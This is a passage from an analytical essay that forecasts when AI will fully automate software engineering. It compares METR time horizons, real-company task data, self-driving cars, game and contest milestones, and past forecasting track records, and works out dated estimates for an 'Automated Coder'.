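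Naam also compares the companies' data with the best model available on September 1, whose 80% horizon he estimates at 26.7 hours. This gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which imply real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But OpenAI's ratio rises from 33 to 133 mostly because its everyday work is being compared with a stronger model, so the matched ratios are better evidence of how messy real work is.

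Greenblatt had estimated a ratio of only two or three and saw no rapid growth. He was writing some months earlier, about 50% horizons, and the choice of success rate turns out to matter a great deal. METR's formula can convert the success rates that OpenAI published into rough horizons. If a typical task is 2.8 hours long in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the results are:

| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
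|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved and is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. Agents became much better at longer tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. The formula is fitted to only two success rates per month, so it would fit perfectly whether or not it was correct, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far below the shortest task in the data. The estimates are still a plausible explanation of how Naam and Greenblatt could both be describing the same agents.

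At 50% success, the gap looks larger than Greenblatt thought. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite in early 2026, which is 14 times OpenAI's 51 minutes. If the best models now manage a 40-hour week, the ratio is 18. David Rein of METR called the 12-hour measurement "extremely noisy" in a comment quoted by Understanding AI, so the difference between 14 and 18 means little. A ratio of 18 is about four doublings, which would put company work about 17 to 21 months behind METR's suite.

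Naam lists three objections to his argument in an addendum. One is that Epoch AI's index may not be the right measure, which is fair, because converting it into hours adds error to every ratio. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not releasing comparable data, but without that data the objection remains open.

The third objection is that some of the real tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system, or to reproduce a result that was wrong to begin with. The agent's attempt counts as a failure even though nobody could have succeeded. METR's set contains few impossible tasks, since people have completed most of them.

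Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. GPT-5's first METR horizons were 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. If 15% of the tasks had been impossible, GPT-5 would have needed to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would have been under 5 minutes, and its 50% horizon about an hour and a half. If more than 20% had been impossible, it would have had no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of Naam's ratio. But if their share stays the same, they shorten the horizon by the same factor every month, so they can't explain why the gap would widen.

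A change in the choice of tasks could explain the flat success rate. METR gives every model the same suite, while researchers give each new model whatever they think it can now handle. If they keep delegating harder tasks until agents fail about as often as before, measured success will stay flat however much the agents improve. The data can't yet distinguish this from a real slowdown in reliability. A forecaster should probably expect the 50% horizon on company work to keep growing at nearly METR's pace, but should be much less confident about reliability, which a company without engineers would depend on.

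### Whether a project is a bundle of tasks

Steve Newman, an engineer who helped create what became Google Docs, argues in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* that even a perfect record on tasks would not be enough, because large projects don't divide cleanly into tasks. An engineer who finishes one part gains a better understanding of the problem, a trick for testing that kind of code, or a small doubt that later combines with twenty others to prompt a new design. All of this is lost if a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory.

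Newman compares two of his own projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in four months, about one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they came up. His next company, Scalyr, spent ten years and about 100 person-years on a system for searching huge quantities of log data. Fixing faults one at a time would have been hopeless there, so engineers had to look through a month of incidents, spot a pattern and find one easy change that would prevent the whole category. When the largest customer left, the company spent months working out a new direction and then years carrying it out. Newman says that he could not have managed the second project at the time he built the first, and that the habits that worked on the small project would often have got in the way on the large one.

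He concludes that software engineering will not be fully automated until AI can lead projects of 100 person-years. Starting from a two-hour horizon, that was about 16 doublings away. Full automation would come around the start of 2035 if each doubling took seven months, or in the early 2030s if each took four. Getting from 50% success to real competence would take more time. If the horizon is now about 40 hours, roughly 12 doublings remain, or about four years at four months each. His 2035 date has therefore lost much of its support, but the early 2030s date is still on course.

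Agents can write their own specifications and tests, as they did in Greenblatt's projects. Several agents can write tests separately so that one agent's mistake doesn't spoil the whole project, and they can keep notes, as the theorem prover built by Requena and colleagues did. This makes up for some of the lost learning, but an agent that misunderstands the client will write the misunderstanding into its specification.

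An agent could, however, turn the clinic's request into the seven questions above and send them to the owner, who could answer them in five minutes. The definition of the Automated Coder allows for this, since a company that laid off its engineers would still have researchers and managers to say what they want. To reach the milestone, AI needs to notice which questions matter and recognize when an answer it got months earlier no longer holds, but it doesn't need to know every answer itself.

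Greenblatt's experience is less encouraging on that point. His agents made mistakes that were obvious to someone who knew little about the project, often because they had lost sight of the larger goal. He expected 15 minutes of human advice every day or so to help a lot, but found the agents only moderately good at taking it.

Another objection came from a reader of Newman's article, who said that in their experience, research projects on language models usually last three or four months and rarely more than nine. The reader added that even the big ones are easy to split into parts. If so, AI research at a company would be easier to automate than software engineering in general. This matters for the Automated Coder, which concerns the leading AI company and not the whole industry. But the objection applies better to experiments than to the systems that train and serve the models. Those systems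 are large and many teams change them for years, so they are more like Scalyr than like a four-month experiment.

### Self-driving cars

Skeptics can point to self-driving cars as a precedent for work with many kinds of rare cases. In 2005 five robot vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race organized by the American military's research agency. By 2010 Google's cars had driven ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, ten years after the California drives. It gave over 14 million rides in 2025, but still in only a handful of cities.

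Waymo did improve steadily in between. Companies testing in California had to report how often a person took over because of a failure or for safety, though each company decided which events to count. The average distance between these takeovers rose from 1,244 miles for Google's cars in 2015 to 29,945 miles for Waymo's in 2020, an average of one doubling every 13 months. METR's estimate for self-driving was slower still, at one doubling every 20 months.

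Even fast improvement takes a long time to prove when failures are rare and serious. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, that chance must fall to 5% when r is the human rate, which requires about 3/r miles without a death. In 2016, the RAND Corporation calculated this distance as 275 million miles. A successful demonstration over a few thousand miles is therefore almost no evidence about the death rate.

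Software work resembles self-driving when a single error does lasting harm. An agent that leaks a clinic's patient records, or deletes them along with the backups, can't undo the harm by trying again. The same is true of errors in code that controls medical devices or moves money. A high average success rate is as uninformative for this work as the ten 100-mile routes were for self-driving. Attackers will also deliberately look for the rare cases where the code fails.

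Most software mistakes can be undone, however. Engineers keep every earlier version of their code, and they can release a change to 1% of users and withdraw it within minutes. Suppose a project involves 200 decisions and an agent has a 1% chance of getting each one seriously wrong. Its chance of making no serious mistakes is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If tests and early users catch nine in ten of the mistakes while the agent can still fix them, the chance that no serious mistake remains is 82%. A self-driving car usually cannot retry a junction. It must also act within a second or so, while a coding agent can work for a day or stop to ask a question.

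Coding agents are also easier to deploy widely than self-driving cars. Waymo has to buy vehicles and sensors, map each city and satisfy its regulators, whereas a company that trusts a coding agent on one project can start it on many others the same day, and most software needs no license. These differences suggest that automated software engineering will take less than ten years from its first impressive demonstrations, except on work where errors are permanent.

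Coding agents are already widely used at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable in a driverless taxi. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, although the agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. This works because the researchers can notice bad results and discard them. Waymo also still keeps staff to advise its cars in confusing situations, years after it removed the drivers. A company with an Automated Coder would have no engineers left to catch mistakes, so the agents would have to catch their own, including those that every test missed.

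## How forecasts built on these comparisons have fared

AI has taken from two to nearly forty years to cross the range of human skill in past domains. The table below compares these crossings and adds two domains. In English draughts (checkers), programs took about 38 years to go from a beginner's level to the best human's, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). On ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph, AI Impacts (2020) counts three years from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's.

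| Domain | Start of the crossing | Matches the best humans | Crossing time | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | Rules, perfect for the result |
| Chess | Ordinary tournament player, late 1960s | 1997 by match, 2006 by rating | 30 to 40 years | Rules, perfect for the result |
| Go | Strong amateur, about 2009 | 2017 | about 8 years (over 30 from beginner) | Rules, perfect for the result |
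| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Not shown | over 20 years | Rules, perfect for the result |
| Dota 2 | Game's release, 2013 | 2019, restricted rules | under 6 years | Rules, perfect for the result |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | Labels from people, some wrong |
| Programming contests | Median contestant, 2022 | 2025 (teams), 2026 (individuals) | 3.6 to 4.4 years | Thorough hidden tests, few errors |
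| Olympiad mathematics | Silver medal, 2024 | 2026 | 2 years from silver | Expert graders |
| Formal proof | Half of PutnamBench, July 2025 | No human scores to match | 15 months from half to all | Proof checker, almost perfect |
| Driving | Ten 100-mile routes, 2010 | Unfinished | over 16 years | Miles without a crash, slow to collect |
| Software engineering | Ordinary professional, perhaps 2025 or 2026 | Unfinished | unknown | Tests for part of the work |

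The differences in speed again have little to do with the quality of the verifier, which was perfect for both draughts and Dota 2. They correspond more closely to when the crossing began. Crossings that began before 1970 took thirty years or more, while the finished ones that began after 2008 took eight or less. Part of this pattern is an artifact, though, because slow recent crossings, such as driving, are still unfinished and so are left out of the comparison.

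Years are also a crude measure because the rows start at very different skill levels. A program that goes from beginner to champion has improved much more than one that goes from a silver medal to a perfect score. Elo ratings can serve as a common unit of progress if tasks can be treated as opponents.

### Treating a task as an opponent

In a Bradley–Terry model, every competitor has a strength, and the odds that A beats B are the ratio of A's strength to B's. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, by the AI researcher Jacob Hilton, applies this idea to an AI model M attempting a task T.

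Give the task a whole number n_T and the AI model a whole number n_M. Draw n_T random numbers for the task, which stand for the difficulty of its parts, and n_M random numbers for the AI model from the same distribution. The model completes the task if its largest number is higher than the task's largest. The idea is that a longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and the hardest part decides the outcome. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the largest, and n_M of them belong to the model, so its chance of success is

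P = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

Now suppose that n_T is proportional to the task's length t, and let h be the length at which n_T equals n_M. Then

P = 1 / (1 + t/h)

The chance of success is one half at t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon should complete two-thirds of half-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a ninth of eight-hour tasks. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, these success rates follow the same S-shaped curve that METR fits.

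It is also the Elo formula. If a competitor's rating is 400 × log₁₀(n), the gap between two ratings gives exactly these odds. Doubling the horizon therefore adds 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 points. Toby Ord, who had proposed a different explanation of METR's curve, replied that steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in underlying strength. Doubling times can therefore be converted to Elo points and back.

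| Record | Elo points a year | Time for strength to double |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines, 1984–2006 | 58 | 25 months |
| Chess engines, 2006–2020 | 47 | 31 months |
| Time horizon, long-run trend | about 210 | 7 months |
| Time horizon, November 2026 estimate | about 400 | 3.6 months |
| Codeforces, AlphaCode to o3 | nearly 500 | 3 months |
| AlphaGo, 2015–2017 | about 1,000 | 1.4 months |

On this scale, coding agents have lately been improving seven or eight times as fast as chess engines did, and a little more slowly than AI improved at programming contests. In chess, the gap between an average player at 1,500 and Kasparov at 2,851 is about 11 doublings, which would take 3.4 years at the coding agents' latest pace. The gap between an ordinary engineer and the best one may be a different size, because rating points in one game have no fixed relation to points in another.

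### What the conversion depends on

The 120-point figure depends on the fitted curve having the slope Hilton's formula predicts, which is 1 when task lengths are in natural logarithms. When Hilton ran METR's code, the AI models' slopes ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5, and most were slightly below 1. The slope for people attempting the same tasks was 0.56. Hilton expected values a little under 1 because errors in the measured task times flatten the curve.

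If the slope is s, each doubling of the horizon adds 120 × s points. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about 285 points a year at the lowest of the models' slopes and 450 at the highest, both several times chess engines' rate of improvement.

A more serious difficulty is that when two models have different slopes, which METR's method allows, no single number describes how much better one is than the other. Suppose an older model has a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.71, and a newer one has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1.13. The newer model is ahead by 136 Elo points on one-hour tasks but by only 35 on four-hour tasks, and it is slightly behind on eight-hour tasks.

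The horizons also depend on how METR fits the curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results become more sensitive to these choices as models solve nearly all the tasks. METR had made a mistake with regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise, and correcting it shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That is a third of a doubling, or about five weeks of progress at the latest pace, so it matters little for forecasts made years ahead.

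Ord's explanation treats a long task as a chain of short, equally difficult steps that must all succeed, so the chance of success is 2^(−t/h). The two formulas nearly agree on short tasks. On tasks a quarter as long as the horizon, Ord's gives 84% and Hilton's 80%, but on tasks four times as long, Ord's gives 6% and Hilton's 20%. If Ord is right, a doubling of the horizon has no fixed value in points. Hilton grants that neither formula is quite true. Ord's leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and Hilton's leaves out failures on parts that are easier than the hardest one.

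Hilton concludes that doubling a model's computing power should also add 120 points. Chess doesn't support this. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the engine Stockfish, rated about 3,400 on 2020 hardware, still reached about 3,000 on a computer from 1997. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, they doubled about 15 times in those 23 years, and each doubling added about 27 points. Forecasters can therefore use Hilton's scale to compare rates of progress, but not to predict progress from the supply of chips.

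### Milestones that came early and late

Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers recorded forecasts across many domains. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and a new group answered the same questions in 2022. Scott Alexander graded both surveys for Asterisk in 2023. The outcomes below for the two mathematics milestones are based on events after his grading. A Lean prover solved nearly all the Putnam problems in January 2026, and AI systems settled well-known open problems later that year.

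| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Outcome | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | Yes |
| Match the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | About 2026 | Yes, in Lean |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 | Yes, in Lean |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | Yes |
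| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 | Yes |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 | Yes |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | No |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | No |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | No |

Checkable milestones did not come early more often than others. By 2023, six milestones had arrived clearly ahead of the 2016 medians. A program can score three of them (simple code, transcribed speech and a scene rebuilt from video), and the other three need a reader's judgment. The two games in the table are exactly scored and still came late. The largest surprises were checkable milestones, though, with research mathematics arriving forty years before the 2016 median and the Putnam about 25 years before.

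The games did not involve Lean, and no large company had much reason to finish them. Mathematics had a verifier, plenty of practice problems and rich companies competing over it. The checkable part of coding has all three, so the mathematics milestones are probably the closer precedent for it.

Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts about right overall, with as many errors in one direction as in the other. That judgment now looks less accurate because of the mathematics milestones. The 2022 group's forecasts were worse. Within a year, nine milestones had happened earlier than the group's median forecasts and none later, and the group had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. A few had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT, released three months afterwards, reached five more, for which the median forecasts had been four to ten years. The group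 predicted the order of the milestones almost as poorly as the dates, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

Alexander suspects that many respondents were rating difficulty more than forecasting. They put easy-sounding things about three years away, medium ones five to ten and hard ones about fifty, whatever the year of the survey. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. In 2016 the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question asked about every occupation. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the median for every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022. Because it moved so far in one year, this median is weak evidence of when the event will happen.

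People with a record of good forecasts may do better, though AI seems hard for them too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasts on 56 resolved AI questions beat a simple statistical baseline by 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 points for the site's questions in general.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a newer test. In each of five areas, Cotra named an easier task with an 80% chance of happening by December and a harder one with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule. Several systems had earned full marks at the olympiad, and AI had proved results worthy of a top journal, although other people doubted that it could write the papers. Video was roughly on schedule. Organizing a wedding for 100 guests was still far off, which Cotra attributed to the agents' reliability and judgment. On average,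 the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. Cotra notes that they were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so the average probably overstates the pace for vaguer work.

### Forecasts about coding

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been much more accurate than the surveys. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions with the results.

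| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repository repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

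SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, since it estimated that only 5–10% of tasks were faulty. A few weeks later, an OpenAI audit suggested that the highest achievable score was around 84%. The forecasters may therefore have overestimated this limit rather than the models' abilities. Their largest error was on revenue, the measure closest to practical usefulness. Many had assumed it would double or triple in the year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

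AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, made similar predictions, including a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* points out that the best score at that time was 75%. *Checking in on AI-2027* replied that the August predictions had come true in September, but it relied partly on a successor to one of the benchmarks the scenario named.

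*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, put quantitative progress at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was closer to schedule. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%, but they had also dropped some predictions, including the old benchmark ones, and that change may explain part of the apparent speedup.

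Forecasts made after AI 2027 came out have mostly underestimated progress. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon to double every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. At that rate, it would have reached one working week in mid-2027, but models got there by November 2026. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, Cotra thought the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours. The November result was about 40 hours, so the January forecast was too low and the March one looks too high, although the measurement is rough and the year isn't over.

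Greenblatt made a larger error about easy-to-verify software tasks, raising his estimate of the gap over METR's suite from fourfold to about twentyfold. That factor of five is 2.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the latest pace. One explanation is that he underrated verifiers. A commenter on Redwood Research's post thinks it matters more that the longest projects are easy to split among a large team of workers who know little about the whole. If so, forecasters can infer less from this error about work that is checkable but hard to divide.

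The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how a correction can go wrong. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier models, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The group then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project 2026). In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of that at under 4%, even under Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

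This is a large forecasting error if the estimate is right, but the estimate is a judgment, not a measurement. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, in which case the same reasoning would put AI's share at only about 1.2.

### Which comparison would have forecast best

In February 2022, AlphaCode had reached roughly the level of a median contestant in programming contests. A forecaster estimating then when AI would beat the best human contestants would have arrived at 2052 by comparison with chess, 2030 with Go, about 2028 with Dota 2, and 2025 with ImageNet. The ImageNet forecast was right, since AI won a programming contest in Baku in September 2025. Hardly anyone would have chosen that comparison, because naming photographs looks less like programming than playing Go does.

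ImageNet also misled one of the most careful forecasts of advanced AI about the efficiency of training, although it was an excellent guide to a crossing time. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need and when somebody could afford it. In a retrospective that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Scott Alexander credits Cotra with being close on spending and chip prices. But Cotra assumed that training methods would improve by about 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 4-fold gain and the second a 243-fold gain. The low figure came mainly from a study of AlexNet, a program for the ImageNet test. By then the easy gains on that task had run out, whereas leading AI systems still had plenty of room to improve.

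For the time horizon, the best guide was the horizon's own recent past. Claude Opus 4.5 stood at 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. METR's three doubling times from that winter give these horizons a year later:

- 19 hours, from the trend since 2019
- 37 hours, from the trend since 2023
- 92 hours, from the trend since 2024

The middle trend came closest to the 40 hours that models reached. But the uncertainty range for that figure is roughly 21 to 91 hours, so the result is only weak evidence against the other two trends.

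A few successes like these prove little, because a forecaster who tries enough comparisons will find one that fits. Suppose there are six candidate classes with no predictive value, and each has a one-in-four chance of giving a forecast close to the truth in each independent test. The chance that at least one passes every test is 82% after one test, 32% after two and 9% after three. Picking out a good class with any confidence would therefore take at least three independent tests. The available tests are not independent, because contests, olympiad mathematics, formal proof and coding all sped up when the same few companies began training reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Successes in these four areas are therefore closer to one independent success than to four.

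Forecasts of benchmark scores can't settle the matter either. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups often agree about the scores but not about what they mean. Lifland, whose median for such systems was around 2031, and Erdil, who has argued that they are decades away, differ mainly on how much a high benchmark score shows about real work.

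## Working out a forecast from several reference classes

A forecaster needs a procedure that shows where disagreements like the one between Lifland and Erdil come from. One that uses reference classes has six steps:

1. State the target event precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened.
2. Choose two or three classes using the seven questions for judging a precedent, before working out any dates.
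3. Turn each class into a date.
4. Correct each date for known differences between the class and the target.
5. Give each class a weight.
6. State a range of dates with probabilities.

The event to forecast is the Automated Coder. METR's coding tasks and programming contests are the obvious reference classes, because the companies trying to automate engineering produced the results in both. Self-driving cars are a useful third class because AI progressed quickly in the other two. They had plenty of funding, but no specification covers every situation they meet, and the milestone has not been fully reached.

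### From a time horizon to a date

Let H be the current 50% horizon, H* the horizon at which the event is supposed to happen, g the factor by which real work shortens the horizon, and d the doubling time. The wait is

d × log₂(g × H* / H)

In November 2026, the horizon H was about 40 hours and its doubling time d was about 3.6 months. Suppose the Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 50 times the current horizon, or 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months, until July 2028.

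This assumes that AI does as well on a company's own work as on METR's tasks (g = 1). Greenblatt's estimate for AI companies suggests g is about 3. Naam found a ratio of 33 at OpenAI but measured it at 80% success, so using it with a 50% horizon is only an illustration. The doubling time could also return to its long-run value of about seven months.

| Cut for real work | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
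|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months (July 2028) | 39 months (early 2030) |
| Threefold | 26 months (January 2029) | 51 months (early 2031) |
| 33-fold | 38 months (early 2030) | 75 months (early 2033) |

An error in the starting horizon matters much less. ErnestScribbler thinks horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster pace.

The reason to use the slower column is that spending on reinforcement learning is expected to reach a limit. *METR Time Horizons* adds that total computing power can't keep growing at its present rate for long either, because after 2030 that would cost trillions of dollars. A forecaster who accepts this should expect the Automated Coder either within a few years or much later, with less probability in between.

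The required horizon is the least certain number in the formula. In their April 2025 forecast, Jurkovic set it at a month and a half and Lifland at ten years, both at 80% success. These are 6.3 doublings apart, or 23 months at the faster pace, which is longer than the whole wait in the table's first cell. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. His one-year requirement is at 80% success, which is harder to reach than the same horizon at 50%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio stays the same, Kokotajlo's requirement adds two and a half doublings to the simple calculation and moves its result from July 2028 to about April 2029.

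### Why a long horizon may not be enough

A model with a one-year horizon at 50% success still fails half of year-long tasks, and a company without engineers would have nobody to notice the failures. Progress on the company's less clearly specified work may also follow a different curve from progress on METR's tasks.

Nobody knows how hard the remaining doublings are, because there are hardly any timed tasks between 40 and 2,000 hours. A forecaster has to assume that the steady rise in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found above 30 minutes continues. The rise may flatten if a year-long project is mostly a string of week-long ones, or steepen if Newman is right that long projects depend on what engineers learn along the way.

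A failed guess from early 2026 shows how loosely usefulness is tied to horizons. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that a six-month horizon, which it expected in early 2028, would let AI roughly double the speed of companies' research. METR's study of Anthropic estimated that progress there was already about twice as fast as before in October 2026, when horizons were closer to a week. If the study is right, AI was that useful more than four horizon doublings earlier than expected. Naam's data, however, suggest that AI is less useful than its horizon implies. Both could be true, because if people check the work, a company can gain a lot from agents that often fail.

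### Dates from games and contests

A crossing time needs no horizon and no doubling time, only the date when AI matched an ordinary professional. If that was the start of 2026, the crossing times give these dates:

| Class | Crossing time | AI matches the best engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 30 to 40 years | 2056 to 2066 |
| Go, from strong amateur | about 8 years | 2034 |
| Dota 2 | under 6 years | before 2032 |
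| Programming contests | 3.6 to 4.4 years | August 2029 to May 2030 |
| ImageNet | 3 years | 2029 |

Choosing chess over contests as the reference class moves the forecast by more than 25 years, whereas moving the starting date by a year moves each forecast by only a year. If computing power now doubles every six months, however, the fifteen or so doublings that the chess crossing took would end in mid-2033. This assumes that software improves correspondingly faster too, so it isn't a strong argument for 2033, but it removes most of the reason to take the original chess date of 2056 seriously.

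The contest dates, by contrast, should be moved later, because contest problems come with complete specifications. The cuts for real work in the horizon table can approximate the effect of this difference. At the faster pace, a threefold cut adds about 6 months and a 33-fold cut adds about 18. Adding these delays to the contest dates gives a range from early 2030 to late 2031.

### From time horizons to measured speed-up

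Because nobody could agree on the required horizon, the AI Futures Project looked for another quantity to extrapolate. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues adopted the speed-up that AI gives software engineers at the leading companies. If u is the speed-up now, u − 1 is the gain over working without AI. They assume that this gain doubles at regular intervals until the speed-up reaches the level U of the Automated Coder:

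wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028.

An advantage over horizons is that the forecast depends less on the requirement. Raising the requirement from 20 to a median of 32, as their full model does, delays the date by only three or four months. The uncertainty is instead in the present speed-up, and estimates of that also vary widely. The formula gives about May 2030 if the present speed-up is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, and September 2027 if it is 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey.

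There are good reasons to doubt the survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold speed-up to mean that Anthropic would value having the AI as much as having its technical staff work four hours in every hour without it, meetings included. The post considers this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier survey, included in Anthropic's February risk report. It found the sample too small and the framing and answer options poor, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

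Counts of code are no easier to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that, if each line is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

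METR's own survey provides a check on the growth rate. METR (2026) asked participants how much AI had raised the value of their work. They answered 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The gain over working without AI went from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, a doubling time of seven months, and would go from 1 to 1.5 in the second, a doubling time of 20 months. Starting from 2 in March 2026, the speed-up would reach 20 in August 2028 at the past rate, or in June 2033 at the forecast rate. Value isn't the same as coding speed, and METR has tentative reasons to doubt the size of the answers. But the participants' expectation of slower growth may not be reliable either, since most forecasters of AI have lately guessed too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters,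 people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress the most.

Lifland and colleagues each combined the speed-up method with two others, one based on time horizons and one on AI companies' revenue. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
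|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method only sets how much computing power and efficiency the Automated Coder requires, and the same model determines the rest of the forecast.

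### What METR found at Anthropic

The forecasts changed in November because of METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

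METR's headline figure of 1.9 comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, and compares the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

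METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, where researchers reported only "signs of life".

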